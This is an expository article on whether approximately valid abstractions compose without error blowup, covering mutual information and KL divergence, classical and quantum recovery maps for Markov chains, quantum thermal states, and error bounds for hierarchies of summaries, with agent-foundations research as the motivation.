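# Do approximately valid abstractions compose without error blowup?

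## What makes an abstraction approximately valid, and what composing it means

An abstraction replaces a detailed description of a system with a shorter one that still supports useful predictions. For example, physicists can describe a gas by its temperature without tracking the positions of its molecules, and programmers can treat a computer as logic gates without considering the electrons in its chips. In probability theory, the shorter description, or summary, is valid if the parts of the system are independent given the summary, so that someone who knows the summary learns nothing about one part by inspecting another. Real summaries meet this condition only approximately. People also rarely use just one summary. They summarise summaries, drop detail from them, and reason from several at once, and small errors may not stay small when they do.

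*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a box of gas at thermal equilibrium as its standard example of a good summary. An observer can learn something about one chunk of the gas by examining another chunk far away, because both have the same temperature. But an observer who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other, because the gas is chaotic. Each collision multiplies the observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help to predict the gas (Wentworth's yearly research update, *The Plan*, 2025).

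Temperature is only an approximately valid summary. Some faint correlation between the chunks may remain that the temperature does not capture, and two chunks of finite size yield slightly different estimates of the temperature. Now suppose that a thermostat in each room of a building summarises the air in this way, a controller keeps only the average for each floor, and the owner sees a single figure for the whole building. Each step introduces a small error. The errors might simply add up, or each layer might magnify the errors of the layer beneath it. We need a unit for measuring these errors to tell the two cases apart.

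### Measuring a leak in bits

The standard unit of information is the bit. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) starts with the surprise of a single event, which yields log₂(1/p) bits of information when an event of probability p happens. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average of this quantity over X's values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. If Y is a copy of a fair coin X that comes out wrong one time in ten, H(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits of Y's entropy are the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the amount of information X provides about Y.

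Conditional mutual information does the same job in the presence of a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditional mutual information counts the bits that X and Y still reveal about each other to somebody who knows Z, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Knowing more can increase this number. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) gives an example with two independent fair coins, X and Y, and a third variable Z that shows whether they differ. The coins share 0 bits without Z, but given Z they share 1 bit, the most that two coins can share, because anyone who knows Z and one coin can work out the other. Adding information to a summary can therefore make it worse. For these two coins, an empty summary is perfect and Z is as bad as possible.

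The last measure compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) of Q from P is

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Scarlett interprets D(P||Q) in terms of data compression. If an engineer builds a code for Q but the symbols come from P, the messages are on average D(P||Q) bits per symbol longer than they need to be. If the symbols are flips of a fair coin and the code is built for a coin that lands heads three times in four, the extra length is about 0.21 bits per flip. If the coins are swapped, it is about 0.19 bits, so the order of P and Q matters.

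### Mediation and redundancy

A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run between variables and each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it, its parents. The diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, for instance, stands for the equation

P(Λ,X₁,X₂) = P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ),

which holds when X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Λ is here a latent, a variable that a model adds in order to summarise or explain the observed ones. Statisticians commonly use such diagrams to define a distribution. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* turns this round: the distribution comes first, and the diagrams express properties that it has, exactly or approximately. Wentworth and Lorell adopt this usage. A distribution satisfies a diagram to within ε if the KL divergence from the true distribution to the diagram's product of factors is at most ε. The diagram makes no claim that all its arrows are necessary,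 so a set of fully independent variables satisfies every diagram one can draw over them.

For the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ this error is a quantity already defined. Write the true distribution as P(λ)P(x₁,x₂|λ) and put it into the formula for KL divergence:

D = Σ P(λ,x₁,x₂) log₂ [ P(λ)P(x₁,x₂|λ) / (P(λ)P(x₁|λ)P(x₂|λ)) ].

The factor P(λ) cancels inside the logarithm. What remains is an average over the values of Λ, and each term in it is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ at that value to the product of their separate distributions. Such a divergence is just another way to write mutual information, as Scarlett shows, and so

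D = I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

If we encode the chunks as though they were independent given the temperature, the extra code length equals the number of bits they still share given the temperature. This number is the mediation error of Λ, and a latent mediates between the parts when its mediation error is zero. For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because for someone who knows the bias, seeing the first roll doesn't help in betting on the second.

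Redundancy is a separate requirement that each part of the system should determine the latent on its own. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch reveals the colour. The redundancy error for part Xᵢ is H(Λ|Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains when only Xᵢ is known. Redundancy can also be written as the diagram Λ ← X₁ → Λ, in which Λ appears twice. Two copies of Λ can be independent given X₁ only if X₁ fully determines Λ, and the formula above then yields I(Λ;Λ|X₁), which equals H(Λ|X₁).

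One of their calculations shows how large such an error is in practice. Somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The majority face of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same one. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where the two majorities can easily differ.

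Some definitions of redundancy are more lenient and allow the latent Λ to contain noise of its own. For two parts, the errors are then I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), which are small when each part adds little information about Λ once the other is known. A thermometer reading with random jitter passes this test but fails the stricter one, because no chunk of gas determines the jitter.

Mediation and redundancy are in tension. A latent that copies all of X₁ mediates perfectly, but X₂ usually doesn't determine it. A constant latent is perfectly redundant because either variable trivially determines it, but it explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent, and temperature is an approximate example.

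### The chain rule

One identity does most of the work in proofs about these errors. For any variables A, B, C and D,

I(A;BC|D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|BD),

where BC means B and C taken together. What the pair BC reveals about A is what B reveals, plus what C adds for somebody who already has B. The proof takes one line. The left side is H(A|D) − H(A|BCD); subtract H(A|BD) and add it back, and the two differences that result are the two terms on the right. Tulsiani's coins illustrate it. Let A be the first coin, B the second, C the variable that shows whether they differ, and let D be empty. The total is 1 bit, of which B contributes 0 and C, given B, contributes 1.

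No term in the identity can be negative, so an upper bound on the left side is also an upper bound on each term on the right. One can also split the left side in the other order, C first and then B, and set the two results equal. Tulsiani's notes use the identity to prove the data processing inequality, by which processing a variable cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z|Y) is zero, so I(X;YZ) equals I(X;Y). Splitting I(X;YZ) in the other order gives I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The second term is not negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

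### Three ways to compose, and four things that can happen

Abstractions compose in at least three ways. Stacking adds a new latent that summarises the latents of the layer below. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, describes a computer this way, with voltages at points on the chip replacing the electrons and an idealised logic circuit then replacing the exact voltages. Coarsening replaces a latent Λ with a function of it, without adding a layer, as when a weather service rounds temperatures to whole degrees. Both chunks of gas still share the decimals after the rounding, and those decimals now count as a leak. Combining derives one independence statement from several others, without adding a summary. If A is independent of B given D, and A is independent of C given B and D, then A is independent of B and C together given D. This follows from setting both terms on the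 right of the chain rule to zero.

That last derivation is exact, meaning that if its premises hold perfectly, so does its conclusion. *Approximate Implication for PGMs* (PGMs are probabilistic graphical models, the family that includes Bayes nets) defines what it means for a derivation to hold approximately when its premises are imperfect. An approximate implication holds with factor λ if the error of the conclusion is at most λ times the sum of the premises' errors. Every approximate implication is also exact, because if the premises have zero error, the conclusion must too. An exact implication doesn't always hold approximately, so that direction has to be proved case by case.

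In the mildest case, λ = 1 and the errors add. Ten layers that each leak 0.001 bits then leak at most 0.01 bits in total, which a designer can plan for.

The errors may also grow by a fixed factor. A factor of two is harmless in a single derivation, but it compounds if it applies at every layer. If each of the ten layers doubles the error it inherits and adds 0.001 bits of its own, the bound at the top is 1.02 bits, more than the entropy of a fair coin flip.

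Worse, premises with error ε may guarantee only a conclusion with error of about √ε. An error of 0.0001 then becomes 0.01, which may still be tolerable, but two more such steps make it 0.1 and then about 0.32. No constant multiple of ε can bound this loss, because the ratio of √ε to ε grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Finally, there may be no bound on the conclusion's error in terms of the premises' errors. The exact implication is true, but even arbitrarily small errors in the premises do not guarantee a small error in the conclusion.

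### Distances that allow a sum

Which of these outcomes occurs depends partly on the choice of measure. Suppose a modeller replaces a distribution P with a simpler one, Q, and then replaces Q with a still simpler one, R. If the measure obeys the triangle inequality, the total error, which is the gap between P and R, is at most the gap between P and Q plus the gap between Q and R. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so adding the two gaps does not always bound the total error.

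Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality. It is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Tulsiani describes it in terms of a guessing game, where it limits how well any test can tell from a single draw which of the two distributions produced it. The Jensen-Shannon distance also satisfies the inequality. It is the square root of the average of the divergences D(P||M) and D(Q||M), where M is the average of P and Q, and it lies between 0 and 1 when logarithms are taken to base 2. Without the square root, the averaged divergence satisfies only a modified version of the inequality. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, use the Jensen-Shannon distance and list the triangle inequality among the key properties that their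 theory of successive simplifications requires.

Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to bits:

total variation between P and Q ≤ √( D(P||Q) · (ln 2)/2 ).

A divergence of 0.01 bits gives a total variation of at most 0.059. So if the temperature of the gas has a mediation error of 0.01 bits, an observer who treats the chunks as exactly independent given the temperature misjudges the probability of any event by at most 5.9 percentage points. Because this bound scales with the square root of the divergence, making it ten times smaller requires an error in bits a hundred times smaller. A proof that starts in bits and has to pass through total variation can also end with a worse rate, of order √ε instead of ε. No general conversion exists in the other direction. If Q assigns probability zero to an event that has a probability of one in a thousand under P, the total variation may be as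 small as 0.001 while D(P||Q) is infinite.

### Why agent foundations needs an answer

Much of the recent interest in the question comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical definitions of concepts such as agent and value. *Natural Abstractions* points out that people value things like apples and music, which are not fundamental physical objects, so a theory of what an agent values must explain what these higher-level things are. Wentworth's natural abstraction programme proposes that many different minds, human and artificial, learn the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. *The Plan* treats understanding abstraction as the bottleneck for a broad range of approaches to alignment and suggests that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous starting point so far.

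Exact natural latents are too rare to serve that purpose. With two observed parts, exact redundancy requires a function of the first and a function of the second that agree with probability 1. Temperature estimates from two chunks of gas agree only approximately, and everyday concepts fit the condition even less closely. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the general properties of dogs as an example. Estimates of these properties from two random samples of a thousand dogs are similar but not identical, and the samples may not be quite independent given the properties.

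Critics of the programme's earlier mathematics raised this point. Its Telephone Theorem describes what information remains, in the limit of infinite distance, after passing through a long chain of intermediate variables. *A rough and incomplete review* objects that the theorem applies only in the infinite case, and that its conclusion is not the limit of any sensible statement about finite cases. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a similar objection using the example of a rotating gear. The gear's speed matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy, so a theory of infinite distances would discard a useful concept. They add that considering finite distances raises new questions, such as whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend into one another.

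Natural latents address part of the objection, because their definition includes an explicit error ε and applies to two chunks of gas in an ordinary box. But Wentworth and Lorell's guarantees concern latents over one set of observed variables at a time. People's concepts often build on other concepts, as a program depends on logic gates and the gates depend on voltages. A guarantee about the voltages extends to the program only if the errors stay small from one level to the next.

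## Rebuilding a chain link by link: recovery maps for classical and quantum systems

The simplest structure in which these errors can accumulate is a chain, where each part depends directly only on the part before it. Suppose a building has thermometers A in one room, B in the corridor and C in a room on the far side, and somebody loses the readings from C. If B accounts for all of the correlation between A and C, someone who knows how C is distributed for each value of B can generate substitute readings from B alone, and the three series will have the same joint statistics as before. If B accounts for only nearly all of it, the substitutes will be slightly wrong. Rebuilding a long chain takes many such repairs, each starting from the output of the last.

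### Sampling a lost variable back

For ordinary random variables the repair is easy to describe. Look at the value b of B and draw C from the conditional distribution P(C|B=b). The rebuilt distribution is

Q(a,b,c) = P(a,b) P(c|b).

Since P(a,b) equals P(b)P(a|b), this is the product of factors for the diagram A ← B → C, with B in the role of the latent. The KL divergence from the true distribution to that product is, as before, the mediation error:

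D(P||Q) = I(A;C|B).

So the repair error, in bits, equals the dependence between A and C that remains once B is known. The rebuilt distribution is also an exact Markov chain, since the new C depends on A only through B.

For example, let A be a fair coin, and let B and C be copies of A that are each independently wrong one time in ten. B is an imperfect summary because C takes its value directly from A. Sampling from P(C|B) reproduces the joint statistics of B and C, but the rebuilt C agrees with A only 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the original. The leak I(A;C|B) is 0.21 bits.

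Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, points out that no other exact Markov chain is closer to P than the rebuilt distribution Q. Any exact chain has the form R(a,b)R(c|b), and its divergence from P is the sum of three terms: I(A;C|B), the divergence of R(a,b) from P(a,b), and the average divergence of R(c|b) from P(c|b). The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero when R is Q. In the classical case, the leak, the error of the repair, and the distance in bits to the nearest exact chain are therefore equal.

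### Many links

Now take a longer chain X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ₊₁. Keep the first two variables, sample X₂ from P(X₂|X₁), then sample X₃ from P(X₃|X₂) using the X₂ just generated, and continue until n variables are new. The rebuilt distribution Q is P(x₀,x₁) times a product of factors P(xᵢ|xᵢ₋₁). The true distribution is P(x₀,x₁) times a product of factors P(xᵢ|x₀,…,xᵢ₋₁), in which each variable may depend on the entire past. The logarithm in the KL divergence turns the ratio of the two products into a sum with one term per rebuilt link, the error of that repair with the whole past in the place of A:

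D(P||Q) = I(X₀;X₂|X₁) + I(X₀X₁;X₃|X₂) + … + I(X₀…Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ₊₁|Xₙ).

The errors add, and they do so as an equality.

This holds even though KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability* (Sutter and Renner, 2017) gives an example that amounts to three coins, which land heads with probability 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The divergence is 0.19 bits from the first to the second and 0.21 bits from the second to the third, but 0.79 bits from the first to the third, about twice the sum. The chain avoids this problem because every term in its sum is an average over the same true distribution P, so nobody has to measure an error starting from an already damaged distribution.

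Each term in the formula must compare the new variable with the whole past, because checking neighbouring triples is not enough. Let X₀, X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins and let X₃ be a copy of X₀. Any three consecutive variables are then independent, so I(X₀;X₂|X₁) and I(X₁;X₃|X₂) are both zero. But I(X₀X₁;X₃|X₂) is 1 bit, and the rebuilt chain completely loses the dependence between X₀ and X₃.

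### States, losses and fidelity

Quantum information theorists had to work much harder for a comparable result. A quantum state gives the probabilities of the outcomes for every possible measurement on a system. Physicists write it as a matrix ρ, and an ordinary probability distribution is the special case where all the off-diagonal entries are zero. Losing part C of a system ABC means keeping only the probabilities for measurements on A and B, which a smaller matrix ρ_AB gives. The classical counterpart is summing P(a,b,c) over c.

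The entropy of a quantum state is the ordinary entropy of its matrix's eigenvalues, and

I(A:C|B) = H(AB) + H(BC) − H(B) − H(ABC),

which agrees with the earlier definition when the state is classical. (Quantum papers usually write a colon between A and C.)

Two measures describe how close a rebuilt state is to the original. The trace distance, the quantum version of total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two states give to any measurement outcome. The fidelity F measures overlap, from 0 for states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty to 1 for identical states. For two classical distributions, F is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes, or the square of that sum, depending on the convention.

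Quantum theory has no direct counterpart of P(C|B). We can't look up the value of B and sample C accordingly, because B need not have a definite value before it is measured, and measuring it generally disturbs its correlations with A. This problem disappears if B is classical while A and C are quantum. *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* (Fawzi and Renner, 2014) shows that the error of the repair then equals I(A:C|B) exactly, as before.

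### From Petz's map to a universal one

A recovery map is any physically possible operation that takes in B alone and returns B and C together. The oldest candidate is due to the mathematician Dénes Petz. It acts on a matrix X describing B by

X → ρ_BC^(1/2) ( ρ_B^(−1/2) X ρ_B^(−1/2) ⊗ 1 ) ρ_BC^(1/2),

where the symbol ⊗ 1 adds a blank system C for the outer factors to fill. The map first divides out the old state of B and then multiplies in the joint state of B and C. For ordinary distributions this means multiplying by P(b,c)/P(b), which is P(c|b), so the Petz map reduces to sampling. The square roots stand on both sides because quantum matrices generally give different products in different orders. Petz proved that his map restores C perfectly whenever I(A:C|B) is zero.

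For decades nobody knew whether a nearly zero value guarantees a nearly perfect recovery. Fawzi and Renner proved that it does. For every state of ABC there is a recovery map whose output has fidelity at least 2^(−I(A:C|B)/2) with the original, or in the form that most later papers use,

I(A:C|B) ≥ −log₂ F.

The two versions define fidelity differently. Fawzi and Renner do not square it, which would make the right-hand side −2 log₂ F, whereas Sutter and Renner square it, which absorbs the factor of 2. For the same pair of states, a leak of 0.0001 bits guarantees a fidelity of at least 0.99997 under the first definition and 0.99993 under the second.

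Their proof showed that a good map exists but did not identify it, and the map might have depended on the full state of ABC, including A, which it does not act on. That dependence would be awkward in a chain, where A stands for the entire past. *Universal recovery map for approximate Markov chains* (Sutter, Fawzi and Renner, 2015) removed it by showing that, for each state of B and C, a single map meets the bound whatever A is. Similarly, we can compute P(C|B) without knowing anything about A. Marius Junge and colleagues then found an explicit formula, which Sutter and Renner reproduce. It is a weighted average of "rotated" Petz maps, one for each real number t, in which the exponents 1/2 become (1 ± it)/2 and t has weight (π/2)/(cosh(πt) + 1). The original Petz map is the case t = 0, and half of the total weight lies between t = −0.35 and t = 0.35. The rotations have no effect on ordinary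 distributions, so the formula again reduces to sampling.

### Approximate chains that are far from every exact chain

If a classical distribution has small conditional mutual information, we can replace it with an exact Markov chain and reason exactly from then on. This does not always work for quantum states. Ibinson, Linden and Winter gave early counterexamples, as did Christandl, Schuch and Winter. Sutter and Renner work through one that needs only the chain rule.

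The fully antisymmetric state of d particles, each with d levels, changes sign when any two particles trade places. In this state, the mutual information between the first particle and all the others is at most 2 log₂ d. The chain rule splits it into d − 1 nonnegative terms of the form I(S₁:S_k|S₂…S_{k−1}), so at least one is no larger than 2 log₂ d/(d − 1). This bound is 0.02 bits for d = 1,000 and 0.00004 bits for d = 1,000,000. But the first particle and particle k remain strongly entangled, which means no mixture of independent states for the two reproduces their joint behaviour. In an exact quantum Markov chain the two outer systems are never entangled, so the trace distance from this state to every exact chain is at least 1/2, however large d becomes.

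A classical distribution with a leak of 0.02 bits lies within 0.084 of an exact chain in total variation. For quantum states, the distance can also depend on dimension. If the sizes of A, B and C stay fixed while the leak shrinks to zero, the state approaches the set of exact chains, because the leak varies continuously with the state and is zero only on that set. But no single rate of approach holds for all dimensions. In any dimension, the leak is at most the quantum version of the KL divergence from the state to its nearest exact chain, so a state close to an exact chain in that sense has a small leak.

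This is consistent with Fawzi and Renner's theorem. Their map rebuilds the antisymmetric state well, but the rebuilt state is not an exact chain, because a quantum recovery map may alter B while it creates C. Anyone composing abstractions therefore cannot substitute an exact chain for the approximate one, and has to track the recovery maps and their errors instead.

### Good recovery with a large leak

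By the classical identity, a small error after sampling from P(C|B) also means a small leak. This inference fails for general recovery maps, and Sutter and Renner's counterexample uses only ordinary random variables. Let A be a random string of m bits. B equals A with probability 1/2 and is otherwise a fresh random string, and C is made from A in the same way, with independent randomness. Sampling C from P(C|B) does badly because in a quarter of all cases the true C equals A but B does not, and a procedure that reads B and leaves it unchanged has almost no chance of producing A in those cases. The leak is at least m/4 − 2.6 bits, or about 22 bits for 100-bit strings.

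A better repair moves the string from B into C and puts fresh noise in B with probability 3/8, leaves B alone and puts noise in C with probability 3/8, and copies B into C with probability 1/4. This produces roughly the right share of cases in which only C matches A. For long strings, no outcome is more than about twice as likely under the true distribution as under the rebuilt one, and the total variation distance between the two is about 1/4, even though the leak grows without limit as the strings get longer.

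The trick depends on disturbing B, and Sutter and Renner prove that nothing else can produce such a gap. For every state and every recovery map,

(KL error of the recovery) + (disturbance of B) ≥ I(A:C|B).

The disturbance term measures how far ρ_AB lies from the nearest state that the map leaves unchanged on A and B. The measure used is the max-relative entropy, the logarithm of the largest factor by which one state can exceed the other. If the map reads B without changing it, the term is zero and the recovery error is at least as large as the leak. The paper also shows that no milder entropy from the same family can replace this worst-case measure.

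Another bound avoids the disturbance term but depends on dimension. If a recovery comes within trace distance Δ of the original, the leak is at most 2√Δ (log₂ dim A + 1), where dim A is the number of levels of A. For a two-level system and Δ = 0.0001, this allows a leak of up to 0.04 bits. A proof that goes from a small leak to a good recovery and back therefore introduces a square root in each direction. In a long chain, where A is the whole past, the bound also grows with the number of systems already in place.

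### A hundred links

If each of a chain's 100 links leaks 0.0001 bits, measured against the whole past, the total divergence in the classical case is exactly 0.01 bits, as it was for the gas. So by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most 0.059.

A quantum chain requires a different argument, because the leaks no longer add up to the divergence of the final state. Fawzi and Renner's theorem limits the trace distance at each link to √(0.0001 · ln 2), or 0.0083. No physical operation can increase trace distance, and noisy ones often shrink it, so the second recovery map cannot amplify the error left by the first. The second map adds at most 0.0083 of its own, and by the triangle inequality the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each link. After 100 links the bound is 0.83, so the recovery could still fail almost completely.

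The ratio between 0.83 and 0.059 is about 14, or 10 times √2. The factor of √2 comes from using fidelity as an intermediate step, and a stronger inequality removes it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, for finite systems, I(A:C|B) is at least the measured relative entropy, which is the largest KL divergence that any single measurement can produce between its outcomes on the original and rebuilt states. The trace distance is also determined by the best single measurement, so applying Pinsker's inequality to that measurement's outcomes gives the classical figure of 0.0059 per link.

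| How the errors combine | Each link | 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| Add the bits, then convert once (classical chains only) | 0.0001 bits | 0.059 |
| Convert each link by Pinsker's inequality, then add | 0.0059 | 0.59 |
| Convert each link through fidelity, then add | 0.0083 | 0.83 |

The factor of 10 is √100, and it comes from taking a square root at every link instead of once at the end. A classical chain handled this way picks up the same factor, so the second row applies to it too, although its true error is at most a tenth of that figure. Most of the gap therefore reflects the method of proof. These inequalities leave open whether some quantum chain actually loses much more than a classical one. Sutter and Renner give one way to add quantum errors in bits, a modified triangle inequality in which the second leg uses the max-relative entropy, but the bounds on recovery do not control that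 worst-case quantity.

### Many local repairs in a thermal state

Physicists have added up errors step by step in this way for systems with far more than 100 links, keeping the total small by making each link's error tiny. They mainly apply this method to thermal states, which describe matter in equilibrium at a given temperature. If the energy is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring particles, a classical thermal state is exactly a Markov chain in space at every positive temperature, meaning that regions A and C are independent given any region B that separates them. Quantum thermal states have this property only approximately, unless the energy terms commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

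Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, proved that the leak through B falls exponentially with the width of B at every positive temperature. Their recovery map simulates a heat bath that acts only on particles in and near the lost region. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of particles in the smaller of the two outer regions, so it is useful for a large patch only when the buffer is very wide. Yang (2026), in *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states*, replaced that number with the number of particles on the region's boundary. The AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro found this result. For a square patch of side s, the required buffer width then grows like s instead of s².

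At high temperature the exponential factor disappears. *A Dobrushin condition for quantum Markov chains* (2025) uses the speed at which a simulated heat bath reaches equilibrium to derive exponential decay for regions of any size. *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial* (Kim, Yang and Lee, 2026) extends this to any three separate regions, including ones that leave out part of the system. The extension is difficult because a bound that holds given all of B implies nothing about the case where part of B is discarded, as happens when someone summarises a summary.

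Fernando Brandão and Michael Kastoryano showed how to combine such local recoveries in *Finite correlation length implies efficient preparation of quantum thermal states* (2016), and Chen and Rouzé follow their argument with the new recovery map. They cover the system with small patches and sort these into a few groups so that no two patches in a group touch. Each round erases all the patches in one group and rebuilds them from their surroundings at the same time. By the triangle inequality, the final error is at most the number of patches times the error per patch. The argument assumes that distant measurements are nearly uncorrelated in the thermal state of every sub-region, including sub-regions with holes.

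Hakoshima, Iwaki and Yoshioka (2026) obtain a similar sum in *Polylog-depth Quantum Thermal Simulation via Local Recovery Channels*. They build a thermal state one site at a time with local Petz maps, assuming a high temperature and effective interactions that stay local. The total error is at most the number of sites N times a local error that falls exponentially with the radius R over which each map acts. Letting R grow like log(N/ε) is therefore enough to keep the total error below ε. For a total error of 0.01, going from a thousand sites to a million increases the leading term in R by only about 60 per cent.

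With exponential decay, a modest amount of extra buffer also offsets the square roots. To lower the 100-link quantum bound from 0.83 to the classical 0.059, each leak would have to be 200 times smaller. If the leak falls by a factor of e for every fixed length of buffer added, each link needs ln 200, or about 5.3, extra lengths of buffer.

Sang and Hsieh (2024), in *Stability of mixed-state quantum phases via finite Markov length*, named this length the Markov length. They studied the toric code, an error-correcting code laid out on a grid, and found that its Markov length diverges at the noise level where the stored information can no longer be decoded and is finite at all other noise levels. According to *Mixed-state phases from local reversibility* (2025), a sequence of local operations can be approximately undone one at a time as long as the Markov length stays finite throughout. *Stability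 of mixed-state phases under weak decoherence* (2025) composes local recoveries in the same way, each with a radius of about the Markov length times the logarithm of a polynomial in the system size divided by the permitted error. It also notes that no single bound on the Markov length can cover all temperatures, since some systems have correlations at every scale at absolute zero.

Noise can make a finite Markov length infinite. Newsom and Levin (2026), in *An Instability of the Quantum Markov Length*, begin with a chain of empty sites that share no information and apply two layers of noise, each acting on neighbouring pairs. However weak the noise, the leak between two long outer segments then falls only as the inverse square of the buffer's width, so the Markov length is infinite. The decay is this slow because the noise happens to leave one collective pattern of the particles unchanged.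 Changing the relative weights of the two sites in each pair, or starting at any positive temperature, restores exponential decay in their model. With inverse-square decay, the patching bound requires much wider buffers. Converting the leak to trace distance gives an error per patch proportional to one over the width, so the buffer would have to widen in proportion to the number of patches to keep the total error fixed.

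## Summaries of summaries: stacking layers and dropping detail

A chain of repairs goes from one room to the next, but many summaries form a hierarchy, like the building's thermostats, floor controllers and single figure for the owner. The quantity that matters in a hierarchy is the dependence that remains between the rooms when only the top figure is known. For ordinary random variables, this is again a sum of leaks, which follows from the chain rule alone.

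### One layer on top of another

Divide a system into blocks X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the air in n rooms, and give each block a summary Sᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ), such as a thermostat reading. The leak of block i is

εᵢ = I(Xᵢ; all other blocks | Sᵢ).

The next layer is a top latent Λ that depends on the blocks only through the summaries, so I(X;Λ|S) = 0, where X is all the blocks and S is all the summaries. Any figure that a controller computes from the thermostat readings meets this condition, even if the controller adds its own random noise. Some hidden causes also meet it, such as the bias of a coin, which is independent of the order of the flips given the number of heads.

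When there are more than two parts, their dependence given Λ is the KL divergence from the true distribution to one in which all the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts this is the familiar I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Let δ be the dependence between the summaries given Λ. Then

dependence between the blocks given Λ ≤ δ + ε₁ + … + εₙ.

The proof starts with the n summaries, whose dependence is δ, and swaps them for their blocks one at a time. When it reaches block i, the other parts are the full blocks X₁ to Xᵢ₋₁ and the summaries Sᵢ₊₁ to Sₙ. Call this collection O. The swap changes only the dependence between part i and O, which rises from I(Sᵢ;O|Λ) to I(Xᵢ;O|Λ). Since Xᵢ determines Sᵢ, the chain rule gives the difference exactly:

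increase = I(Xᵢ;O|Sᵢ,Λ).

This looks like the leak, except that Λ stands behind the bar, and conditioning on an extra variable can create dependence. So the next step moves Λ to the front. By the chain rule, I(Xᵢ;OΛ|Sᵢ) equals I(Xᵢ;Λ|Sᵢ) + I(Xᵢ;O|Sᵢ,Λ), which means the increase is at most I(Xᵢ;OΛ|Sᵢ). Splitting that quantity in the other order gives

increase ≤ I(Xᵢ;O|Sᵢ) + I(Xᵢ;Λ|Sᵢ,O).

The term I(Xᵢ;O|Sᵢ) is at most εᵢ, because the other blocks determine everything in O. The term I(Xᵢ;Λ|Sᵢ,O) is zero, because Sᵢ and O determine every summary and, by the condition on Λ, Λ carries no further information about the blocks. Each swap therefore adds at most εᵢ, and n swaps add at most the sum of the leaks.

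Without the condition the bound fails. Suppose two rooms each contain an independent fair coin and both summaries are constants. The leaks and δ are all zero. But if an inspector bypasses the summaries, looks at the coins directly and sets Λ to show whether they differ, the coins share a full bit given Λ, and I(X;Λ|S) is 1 bit instead of 0. A small bypass loosens the bound only slightly, because the terms I(Xᵢ;Λ|Sᵢ,O) from all n swaps add up to exactly I(X;Λ|S), and the bound grows by that amount once, however many blocks there are.

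### Three layers and thirteen leaks

Take a building with eight rooms, two on each of four floors. Each room has a thermostat reading, each floor's controller turns its two readings into a floor summary, and the owner's figure Λ depends only on the four floor summaries. Suppose every leak is 0.01 bits. Each room shares 0.01 bits with the other rooms given its own reading, each floor's pair of readings shares 0.01 bits with the other readings given the floor summary, and the floor summaries have 0.01 bits of dependence given Λ.

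We start at the top with the 0.01 bits between the floor summaries. Replacing the four floor summaries with their pairs of readings adds at most 0.01 bits per summary, which brings the total to at most 0.05. Replacing the eight readings with the air in the rooms adds at most 0.01 bits per reading, which brings the total to at most 0.13. The four floors therefore share at most 0.13 bits given Λ. By Pinsker's inequality, someone who treats the floors as independent given Λ misjudges the probability of any event by at most 21 percentage points.

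This bound covers only dependence between floors. The dependence between the two rooms on one floor may be much larger, because a floor summary only has to capture what its floor has in common with the others.

The sum has one term for every node in the hierarchy, so it grows with both the number of layers and their width. A binary tree with ten layers has 1,023 nodes, so a leak of 0.001 bits at every node allows 1.02 bits between the tree's two halves. Ten layers that each double the error they inherit give the same total. The sum grows exponentially with the number of layers in such a tree, even though each node only adds its own leak.

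Much of this growth can be real. Suppose 1,000 blocks form 500 pairs, and the members of each pair share 0.01 bits that no summary records. Each block then leaks 0.01 bits, so the bound is 10 bits. The true dependence is 5 bits, because each of the 500 pairs contributes 0.01 bits.

The error bound is much smaller for predictions about two particular rooms, because applying the swaps to those rooms alone involves only the nodes on their paths to the top. In the building, two rooms on different floors share at most 0.05 bits given Λ: 0.01 at the top, 0.02 for the two floors and 0.02 for the two rooms. In the ten-layer tree, two leaves in opposite halves have 19 nodes on their paths, so they share at most 0.019 bits. A deep hierarchy can therefore work well for reasoning about a few distant parts even when it is a poor model of the whole system.
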